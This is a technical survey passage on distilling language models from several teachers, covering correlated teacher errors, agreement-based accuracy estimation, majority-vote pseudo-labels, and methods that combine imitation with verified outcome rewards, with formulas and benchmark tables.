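| | Independent errors | All fail together on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by one teacher | 10% | 10% |
| Errors by the majority | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Problems on which the teachers disagree | 27% | 14% |
| Errors among unanimous answers | 0.14% | 5.8% |

When the teachers share failures, a developer who discards every disputed problem loses 14% of the data and gets the same error rate as voting would give. The developer could discover this only by checking a random sample of the agreed answers against ground truth.

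Averaging across teachers can soften one teacher's confident error, but the effect depends on whether the developer averages advantages or probabilities. In the earlier example, the student gave a correct token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.005, so the advantage was −4.8. If two other teachers give the token 0.6, averaging the three advantages gives −1.6, while averaging the probabilities first gives −0.4.

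A standard formula summarises how much overlapping errors reduce the value of a group. If k teachers are each right with probability p and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the share of them that is right has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Independent teachers would have the same variance if their number were

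$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Five teachers with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent ones. Adding more teachers never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The effective number doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of problems on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example with shared failures, that share is 5%. Teachers that are wrong 40% of the time on a quarter of the problems and never on the others also average 10% errors, with a correlation of 0.33. A majority of three such teachers is wrong 8.8% of the time, which is worse than in the shared-failure example, but a majority of 101 is wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

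A simple majority vote also isn't always the best rule for choosing training data, because accepting a wrong solution may do more harm than discarding a correct one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the measured errors of 28 language models to choose how many votes an answer should need, based on how harmful each mistake is.

### How often language models share errors

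*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

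Random choice is a low bar, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models go wrong on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, include both in a single score,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is how often two models agree, based on the probabilities they give to each option, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. Independent models score 0. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

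Goel and colleagues also used smaller models as teachers to label training data for larger students. The teachers had already trained on the task and were 4.1 points more accurate than the students at the start, but the students finished 3.3 points ahead of them. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between gains and similarity of mistakes was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. This gives developers some reason to choose, among equally good teachers, the one whose mistakes are least like the student's.

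More recent measurements also show that models' errors overlap a lot. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving weak models an equal vote may explain part of the majority's shortfall. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from one small model were typically worth 1.08 independent ones, and 30 from different models were worth 1.65.

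Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges of which of two responses was better. That is closer to a teacher's task in on-policy distillation. These are their results on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
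| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies shared more of their errors than the three from Google did. All 11 judges together had the highest effective number, but their majority vote was less accurate than that of the best three, so a developer shouldn't choose teachers by effective number alone.

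Mistakes in the benchmark could account for much of the 0.56 correlation, because when a reference label is wrong, good judges that all give the true answer are counted as sharing an error. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three judges with independent errors and 92% measured accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.56. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they tested open-weight judges, which made so many real errors that the few added by wrong labels hardly mattered. Better evidence that judges share real errors comes from a safety dataset on which the same three leading models matched 71% of the labels and had a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels could explain that result only if about a quarter of them were wrong, though judgements of safety are partly a matter of opinion.

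A low correlation between votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered the labels so that the majority was wrong on pairs where judges biased towards one answer position had swayed the vote. Changing 20% of all labels this way lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the implied effective number of independent votes from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority became less reliable.

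### Why the errors overlap

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) lists shared training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and distillation among the reasons to expect different models to make related errors. Two teachers that learned from the same faulty explanation can have the same misconception. Teachers sold by different companies can still inherit the same systematic errors if they were distilled from one model.

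*Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each model family one vote, so that eight near-copies don't get eight votes. This helps only if models from different families share fewer errors than models from the same family. On RewardBench, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models, so giving each company one vote would have helped little there.

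Greater capability can raise the correlation between teachers' errors without adding any shared mistakes. Suppose three teachers all fail on the same 5% of problems, and each also gets a random 10% of the remaining problems wrong. The correlation between their errors is 0.31. If better training cuts the random errors from 10% to 2%, the correlation rises to 0.71, although the majority vote's error rate falls from 7.7% to 5.1%. Voting then improves less on a single teacher, because each teacher already makes fewer random errors.

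There is only weak evidence that models also share errors because some questions are hard for all of them. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between leading judges on RewardBench almost unchanged, at 0.47, and Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how accurate several observers are without knowing any correct answers. The idea is easiest to see with yes-or-no problems and independent errors. Teachers i and j, with accuracies a_i and a_j, agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate A_ij therefore satisfies

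$$2A_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Three teachers give three such equations, which yield

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If every pair agrees 82% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.64. Each teacher is then 90% accurate, assuming all of them do better than chance.

With more teachers and more possible answers, the method starts from a guess at each teacher's accuracy and alternates between two steps:

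1. Use the current accuracies to calculate the probability γ_q(v) that answer v to problem q is correct.
2. Set each teacher's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave:

$$\pi_e = \frac{1}{|Q_e|}\sum_{q \in Q_e}\gamma_q(a_{e,q})$$

Here Q_e is the set of problems that teacher e answered, and a_{e,q} is its answer to problem q. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. This simplified version uses one accuracy per teacher. *SkillAggregation* (2024) presents a fuller version, in which a judge can have different accuracies on items whose true answer is yes and items whose true answer is no.

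The estimates then set the weights in a vote. If m is the number of rival answers, a teacher with accuracy π gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{\pi\,m}{1-\pi}$$

On yes-or-no problems, a teacher that is right 90% of the time gets a vote with weight 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets a vote with weight 0.41, so the better teacher outvotes five of the weaker ones combined.

All of this assumes that the teachers err independently. In the earlier example, where three 90%-accurate teachers fail together on 5% of problems, each pair agrees 90.5% of the time, and the formula puts their accuracy at 95% because it counts the shared failures as successes. The estimates are further off when two teachers are clones that always give the same answer. If teachers 1 and 2 are clones, teacher 3 errs independently and all three are 90% accurate, the formula rates the clones at 100% and teacher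 3 at 82%. The weighted vote would then follow the clones whenever they were wrong. As *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* explains, without an assumption about how errors are related, agreement can at best narrow each teacher's accuracy to a range.

Even so, the method can produce useful weights. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applied it to nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions. A plain majority vote was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model. Averaging the models' distributions over answers raised accuracy to 71.4%, and weighting the models by their estimated accuracies raised it to 76.9%. Weights based on true labels did no better, at 76.2%.

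But the method's confidence in its answers averaged 99.1%, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which answers to trust. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than independent models would. The method also counted eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence, which probably raised its confidence further. Adding a term for wrong answers that several models tend to give slightly lowered accuracy. A developer can set the weights from the models' agreement, but needs ground truth to measure how often the weighted vote is wrong.

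### Agreement in place of a verifier

A developer without a verifier can sample several answers to a problem and treat the most common one as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. A small sample may miss the model's usual answer, and taking more samples will correct this. The usual answer may also be wrong, in which case more samples make the problem worse. If a teacher is right 45% of the time on a yes-or-no problem, the majority of five samples is right 41% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 16%.

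Most of the recent experiments use the student's own samples, with no teacher. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the training updates from majority-vote labels with those from true labels. On five models, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, once differences between batches were averaged out. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

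The explanation is that each update combines hundreds of problems. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, the pushes largely cancel, while correct labels share a direction and add up. In a large batch where a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the size of the misleading part relative to the correct update approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

where s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the pushes from label errors and from correct labels, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each kind lines up across problems. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the rewards, the direction of the update stayed the same. Reversing the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, destroyed it.

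A teacher's systematic errors are more like the common rule. The comparison also averages over a broad set of mathematics problems, so it could look nearly perfect even if every label on conditional probability was wrong. And although the updates matched, training on true labels still gave better results by the end of the run.

Longer majority-vote training can also destroy a model's accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a student trained this way ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the feedback loop behind such failures, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more popular in the next round. Labels from a fixed teacher avoid this loop because they don't change as the student trains, but they still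 contain any systematic errors the teacher makes.

A stricter filter might use an answer only when the samples agree strongly. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it has a large share of the samples and a clear lead over the next most common answer. This removes many labels that rest on a few chance matches, but a consistent misconception passes easily. Disagreement and the share of wrong majorities both rise sharply with difficulty, so the filter will tend to keep easy problems for the student to learn from.

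### Comparing steps from different solutions

Two teachers can reach the same answer by different steps, so comparing their solutions line by line can flag differences that aren't errors.

One approach is to match the teachers' steps by meaning. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and pairs the steps whose embeddings are most similar. If one teacher uses two lines for what another does in one, the method first merges the two lines. It then looks for a sequence of good steps that also follow from one another. Steps with similar embeddings can still disagree, as with "x = 3" and "x = −3".

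Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, avoid the matching problem by having every teacher continue from the same prefix. Each proposes one next step, under instructions to mark its steps in the same way. A scoring model then reads each extended solution τ and rates it by how well it predicts the known correct answer:

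$$S(\tau) = \left[\prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_m \mid \tau, a_{<m})\right]^{1/M}$$

where a_1 to a_M are the answer's tokens. The method keeps the four best partial solutions, asks for another step on each, and continues until a solution is complete. With three teachers and 817 mathematics problems, Yun and colleagues got better training data this way than by choosing or merging complete solutions.

Calculating the score requires the correct answer to every problem, and a false step can still score well if it happens to point towards that answer. The scoring model was also one of the three teachers, so it may have given higher scores to steps that resembled its own.

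On-policy distillation makes it easier to compare teachers, since they can all score the same tokens written by the student. But a low score from one teacher may reflect a difference in approach or wording rather than an error by the student.

### Training one student with several specialists

According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, among others, distilled several specialists into one student, and most such methods pick the teacher by subject. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found at three model sizes that a student taught this way did no better than one taught by the best single specialist until the researchers rescaled the feedback in each subject.

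In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between specialists was the cause. They trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following from the same 3-billion-parameter model, then distilled them into another copy of that model. Plain routing recovered only 35.6% of the improvement the specialists had made in their own subjects.

The three specialist teachers' highest and lowest probabilities for the student's tokens differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens on which the teachers disagreed most lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Averaging their log-probabilities wherever they roughly agreed lowered it by 0.8 points. A specialist may differ from the others because it is stronger in the subject, so removing the tokens they disagree on can remove what the student most needs to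 learn.

The main problem was the length of the answers. Instruction-following problems made up 20.3% of the total but only 0.99% of the tokens, because their answers were short. Three changes raised the recovery to 83.4%: balancing the subjects' weights, giving more weight to subjects where the student was furthest behind, and updating the scores more often.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, had more success with agreement between specialists. They compare each teacher's log-probability for a token with that of a frozen reference model, and multiply the routed teacher's signal by

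$$\lambda_t = 1 + c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_t^{\text{routed}}-\ell_t^{\text{ref}}}{\tau}\right)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_t^{\text{other}}-\ell_t^{\text{ref}}}{\tau}\right)$$

within fixed limits. The signal gets stronger if both teachers favour the token more than the reference does, or both favour it less, and weaker if they pull in opposite directions. The method also adjusts the parameter updates to reduce conflicts between subjects. When a student learned medicine together with mathematics or code, the whole method raised its medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points over plain routing.

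That gain comes from fitting two subjects into one model. Tian and colleagues don't treat the second teacher as a judge of medical facts, and a mathematics specialist is unlikely to catch a wrong drug dose. To get a useful second opinion, a developer needs another teacher that knows the subject and makes different mistakes.

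## Combining imitation of the teacher with rewards for correct outcomes

An outcome reward can counteract even the errors that all the teachers share, because it doesn't depend on any of them. *Verify Before You Distill* used a gate to choose between imitation and the outcome reward for each problem. A developer can also apply both to the same solution, or move gradually from one to the other during training.

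### What each signal contributes

For a 2,000-token solution, the teacher returns 2,000 scores, one per token, and the verifier returns a single 1 or 0. The teacher's scores are biased wherever the teacher is wrong or its approach doesn't suit the student. The verifier's score depends on whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't show which tokens made it right or wrong.

*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the two signals on a common footing by treating imitation as a reward too. The teacher's implicit reward for token a after prefix s is

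$$d(s,a)=\log\frac{p_T(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where p_ref is a fixed reference model, such as the student before training. Maximising this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference, is the same as reverse-KL distillation.

The two rewards can still conflict. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a small imitation step always brings the student closer to the teacher, unless the two already agree. The step's effect on the student's success depends on whether the student tends to succeed more often after the tokens the teacher favours. In the earlier example, the student gave tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher preferred A. If the student succeeds 30% of the time after A and 60% after B, imitating the teacher lowers its success rate.

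### Adding the two losses

The simplest combination adds an imitation term to the GRPO objective. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, do this in a way that gives each token the weight

$$\hat A_i + \beta \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}$$

where Â_i is the solution's outcome advantage and β sets the strength of imitation.

They also tried adding the teacher's log-ratios to each solution's reward before computing the advantage, and training collapsed early. The sum of the log-ratios may have been too large. At their usual β of 0.002, a 10,000-token solution with an average log-ratio of −0.1 would lose 2 points, twice what a correct answer earns, so length and style would affect the reward more than correctness.

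The version with two separate terms trained stably. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Before this stage | 51.4% |
| Copying the teacher's solutions | 51.5% |
| GRPO | 54.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 56.1% |
| Both, β fixed at 0.002 | 56.8% |
| Both, β falling from 0.005 to 0.001 | 57.2% |
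| Teacher | 72.5% |

The combination beat distillation alone by about one point at most, which is a small return for adding a verifier.

With β at 0.002, the teacher's term is too small to outweigh the outcome advantage on any single token. A confident error with a log-ratio of −4.8 contributes about −0.01, while the outcome advantages in a group with mixed results have a standard deviation of 1. The teacher still influences training because the outcome advantages in a group sum to zero, so they partly cancel on tokens that right and wrong solutions share. On problems where all the attempts have the same result, the teacher's term is the only term left.

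Xu and colleagues also tried switching imitation off for correct solutions, because the imitation term can penalise a correct solution just for differing from the teacher's. Accuracy hardly changed, but the student wrote shorter answers. Switching imitation off for a whole group of attempts when any one of them succeeded helped less.

The combination can also do worse than imitation alone. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran KDRL with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student reached 25.0% on AIME 2024 with KDRL, compared with 22.3% with GRPO and 32.1% with forward-KL distillation.

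### A better teacher that lowers the student's success rate

Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that adding a reward to imitation doesn't guarantee improvement, even with a better teacher. Their counterexample is a task with two moves. The first is a choice between a safe and a difficult route, and the second succeeds or fails. The table uses their construction with its parameter ε set to 0.1.

| | Student | Teacher |
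|---|---|---|
| Takes the difficult route | 10% | 90% |
| Succeeds on the difficult route | 10% | 90% |
| Succeeds on the safe route | 90% | 90% |

The student's overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the teacher's is 0.90.

Let the training objective be the reward plus λ times forward-KL imitation, both on the same per-token scale. For a small update of size η, the student's success rate changes by about

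$$\eta\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim S}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\bigl[A^S(h_t,a)^2\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\bigl[A^S(h_t,a)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here S is the student, T the teacher and h_t the prefix before move t. A^S(h,a) is again the effect of action a on the student's chance of success. The first term is the gain from the reward and is never negative. The second is the effect of imitation. The calculation goes as follows:

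1. Before the first move, the student's chance of success is 0.82. Taking the difficult route lowers it to 0.1, an advantage of −0.72. Taking the safe route raises it to 0.9, an advantage of +0.08.
2. The teacher takes the difficult route 90% of the time, so the average advantage of its first move is 0.9 × (−0.72) + 0.1 × 0.08 = −0.64.
3. On the difficult route, the teacher's second move has an average advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = +0.80. The student gets there only 10% of the time, so this adds 0.08. On the safe route the two models do equally well, which adds nothing. The imitation total is −0.56.
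4. For the reward term, the average squared advantage is 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.0576 at the first move. At the second move it is 0.09 on either route. The total is 0.1476.

The change is therefore about η(0.1476 − 0.56λ), which is negative when λ is above 0.1476/0.56, or about 0.26.

The teacher succeeds 90% of the time whether it takes the easy route or the difficult one. When the student copies the teacher's first move and takes the difficult route, its chance of success drops from 90% to 10%. Imitation also teaches the student how to finish the difficult route, but at first this helps only in the one in ten attempts in which the student takes that route, while the change in the first move affects every attempt.

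The harm may be temporary. If the student only imitated the teacher, moving towards it by the same proportion at every point, its success rate would fall to about 70% and then climb to 90%. A student would stay worse off if it were too small to learn the second move or stopped training early.

Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any positive λ, the combined update does harm on some task of this kind. When λ is small, this happens only on extreme tasks. With λ = 0.002, the update does harm only if the student succeeds on the difficult route less than about once in a thousand attempts. The result therefore probably matters most to developers who give imitation a large weight, although KDRL's β isn't directly comparable to λ because KDRL uses a different KL direction and rescaled rewards.

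### Keeping solutions on which teacher and outcome agree

Instead of adding the signals, a developer can use the outcome to decide which of the student's solutions the teacher may influence. Let L_T and L_S be the log-probabilities that the teacher and student give to a whole solution. Akhondzadeh and colleagues keep solution i if

$$(A_i>0\ \text{and}\ L_T>L_S)\quad\text{or}\quad(A_i\le 0\ \text{and}\ L_T<L_S)$$

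where A_i is its GRPO advantage. They then apply ordinary reverse-KL distillation to what is left.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, use the verifier's result R directly and keep a solution if

$$(2R-1)\,G\ge 0,\qquad G=\frac{L_T-L_S}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Both rules aim to keep correct solutions that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and wrong ones that it rates as less likely. They differ when every attempt at a problem is correct. Every GRPO advantage is then zero, so the first rule treats correct solutions as failures. It keeps the ones that the teacher rates as less likely than the student does, and training pushes the student away from them. Using R instead of A_i avoids this.

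Akhondzadeh and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into one with 1.5 billion. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, the gate raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 53.7%. On an instruction-following test, the student scored 52.2% before training and 48.7% after training with the gate, so the gate only partly prevented the damage from distillation. The share of tokens that passed the gate fell from about 90% to 70% during training.

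Gan and colleagues report larger gains over plain distillation:

| Student | Subject | Plain distillation | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 40.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Code | 55.0% | 59.0% |

The filter increased training time by only about 2%. But the paper doesn't compare these students with models trained using GRPO, even though its Qwen3 mathematics teacher was made by running GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base with the same problems. As with the AllSpark gate, the student may not have needed a teacher.

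This filter discarded 49% of the solutions from the 8-billion-parameter student and 68% of those from the DeepSeek student. Most of the discarded solutions were correct. Log-ratios are negative on average, and G was negative for 94% of the first student's solutions and 92% of the second's. At most 6% and 8% of their solutions could therefore have been wrong ones that the teacher favoured, so correct solutions made up at least 88% of the discards for each student. Both students trained mainly on their own wrong solutions, with the teacher's signal steering them away from those solutions.

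The discarded solutions weren't useless. Gan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter student on different subsets:

| Solutions used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.3% |
| All | 44.3% |
| Only those the filter discards | 43.4% |
| All except correct ones that the teacher rates lower | 45.3% |
| All except wrong ones that the teacher rates higher | 45.8% |
| Only those the filter keeps | 49.4% |

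Training only on the supposedly misleading solutions worked almost as well as training on everything. This resembles the result of Ding and Zhang, whose students improved equally on solutions with right and wrong teacher signals. The gain in the last row is harder to explain. Once the correct solutions that the teacher rates lower are removed, also removing the wrong ones it rates higher adds 4.1 points, although these are only about 6% of the data. An effect this large from so few solutions should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

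*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) applies a finer filter, token by token. It sets a token's score to zero if the score conflicts with the outcome, meaning it is negative in a correct solution or positive in a wrong one. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *DuoOPD* that this leaves correct solutions almost unreinforced. The teacher rates most of the student's tokens lower than the student does, even in correct solutions, so most scores in those solutions become zero and the average was only 0.08 to 0.09.

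Their remedy replaces the hard cutoff in correct solutions with the smooth function

$$\log(1+e^{d})$$

where d is the token's log-ratio. This is always positive. A correct token with a log-ratio of −4.8 gets +0.008 instead of a strong push in the wrong direction, and a token with a log-ratio of zero gets +0.69. In wrong solutions, the score is −log(1 + e^(−d)), which is always negative.

The method also checks one teacher solution to each problem in advance. If only the teacher solved the problem, it can read its own verified solution while scoring the student's failed one. If only the student solved it, every token in the student's solution gets the same positive score, so the teacher's scores for individual tokens have no effect.

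| Training | Qwen3, 0.6B student | Llama, 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 64.4% | 67.3% |
| Hard cutoff | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| *DuoOPD* | 67.0% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | 79.3% | 72.7% |

These are averages over biology, chemistry and physics questions. The Llama student scored slightly higher than its teacher. Yu and colleagues found that the smooth function alone did about as well as the hard cutoff, so most of the gain came from treating cases differently depending on which model had succeeded. On questions about materials, the method scored 54.7%, lower than plain distillation's 55.5%.

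*SG-OPD* (2026) strengthens imitation on tokens where the teacher's preference agrees with the verified outcome, by extrapolating beyond the teacher's own probabilities. It leaves the conflicting tokens alone. Extrapolating on every token lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on four mathematics contests from 27.6% to 24.7%, but extrapolating with the same strength on only the agreeing tokens raised it to 28.8%.

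However, if the student's only mistake is in the last line, the correct steps before it also count as failures. When the teacher favours those steps, *SG-OPD* classifies them as conflicts, and *DuoOPD* lowers their probability.

### Weighting the teacher's choices by their value to the student

In the two-move example, imitation did harm because it ignored how much each action was worth to the student. Sabbaghi and colleagues propose multiplying each teacher action by that value. At each prefix h, training maximises

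$$\sum_a T(a\mid h)\,A^S(h,a)\,\log S_\theta(a\mid h)$$

where S_θ is the student during the update and S is a frozen copy from before it. An action that helps the student becomes more likely, and one that hurts becomes less likely, in proportion to the teacher's probability for it.

Computing A^S directly would mean trying out each action and letting the student finish many times, but the student's ordinary attempts are enough. Let a be the token that the student wrote, R the final reward and b a baseline, which is the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The student chose a with probability S(a), so weighting it by

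$$w=\frac{T(a\mid h)}{S(a\mid h)}$$

turns an average over the student's choices into one over the teacher's. Let Q(h,a) be the student's chance of success after action a, and V(h) its chance before choosing. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-b)\,w\log S_\theta(a\mid h)\bigr]=\sum_a T(a\mid h)\,\bigl(Q(h,a)-b\bigr)\log S_\theta(a\mid h)$$

The second piece doesn't depend on which token the student wrote:

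$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[(R-b)\sum_a T(a\mid h)\log S_\theta(a\mid h)\Bigr]=\sum_a T(a\mid h)\,\bigl(V(h)-b\bigr)\log S_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels b and leaves Q − V, which is A^S. The difference between the two quantities in square brackets is therefore an unbiased estimate of the objective, provided the student gives nonzero probability to every action the teacher might take.

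After an above-average result, training raises the probability of the student's token, more strongly if the teacher also gives it a high probability, and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives. After a below-average result, it does the reverse.

The improvement theorem says that for a small enough update, the new student S⁺ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S^+}\bigl[A^S(h,a)\bigr]=\frac{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\bigl[A^S(h,a)^2\bigr]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim T}\bigl[A^S(h,a)\bigr]}\ge 0$$

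at every prefix. The squares make the numerator non-negative. The total change in the student's success rate is the sum of these averages along its new solutions, so it can't be negative either.

In the two-move task, an update with η = 0.1 raises the student's success rate from 0.82 to about 0.88. A plain imitation update of the same size lowers it to 0.77.

The step size η has to be small because the update can't take more probability from an action than the student gives it. The student takes the difficult route 10% of the time, and the update removes 0.648η from that probability before rescaling, so η must be below about 0.15. The theorem also assumes exact advantages and a separate update at every prefix. Real training estimates the advantages from a few attempts and changes parameters that all prefixes share, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

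In practice the weight w can be huge, so the method limits it to 4. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the method treats the teacher's probability as 0.004. This keeps training stable, but the student learns little from suggestions it would almost never have tried.

The table compares the method with others on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher for mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter one for code.

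| Benchmark | GRPO | Forward-KL distillation | KDRL | Advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training problems | 71.8% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 78.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 51.4% | 61.8% | 55.8% | 65.1% |
| HMMT | 10.6% | 16.0% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 71.8% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| HumanEval, best of ten | 87.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 86.5% |
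| MultiPL-E | 31.1% | 33.3% | 31.0% | 32.5% |

The combined method did best on four of the seven benchmarks. GRPO or plain distillation did best on the other three, though the difference on HMMT is too small to mean much.

The method also works when the teacher is a copy of the student that can read the correct solution. With this setup, an 8-billion-parameter student reached 52.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.7% for ordinary self-distillation. On a biology test, however, the method lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 36% to 32%, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 44%. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the method beat GRPO on the same test by 54% to 42%. The test had only 50 questions, so each of these 12-point gaps between methods is a difference of six answers and should be treated with caution.

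When every attempt at a problem fails, R equals b for each attempt, so the estimate is zero. Sabbaghi and colleagues used four attempts per problem. A student that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all four attempts 66% of the time, and in those cases the teacher contributes nothing.

### Moving from teacher to reward as the student improves

GRPO has the same gap, because it learns only from differences between attempts. If the student solves a problem with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability

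$$(1-p)^K$$

If a student solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 85% when p is 1%, 18.5% when p is 10% and 0.3% when p is 30%. A weak student therefore gets no outcome signal from most hard problems, so even a biased teacher can be better than nothing. As the student improves, the reward becomes more informative and the teacher's bias matters more.

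Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, describe the cost of keeping the teacher too long. Suppose that near the best parameters θ*, both losses are quadratic with the same curvature, and that pure imitation would settle at θ* + b. Minimising the reward loss plus λ times the imitation loss then settles at

$$\theta^*+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b$$

With λ = 1, the student stops halfway between the two and keeps a quarter of the excess loss that pure imitation would leave. Only lowering λ removes this loss, however long the student trains.

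The method chooses the training signal separately for each problem. If all 16 of the student's attempts fail and a correct solution is available, the student imitates the teacher on that problem. If any attempt succeeds, the student trains with GRPO on the whole group of attempts. As the student's success rate p rises, imitation becomes less frequent without a preset schedule. In biology, the share of groups with no correct attempt fell from about 22% at step 50 to 3% at step 350.

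On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.7% with GRPO, 65.7% with imitation throughout, and 70.3% with this method. Imitating on every failed attempt, even when another attempt had succeeded, gave 66.0%. The size of the lead is uncertain because the result depended on the number of candidate tokens in the imitation loss. Across five values of this setting, the method beat imitating on every failed attempt by 1.4 to 6.8 points.

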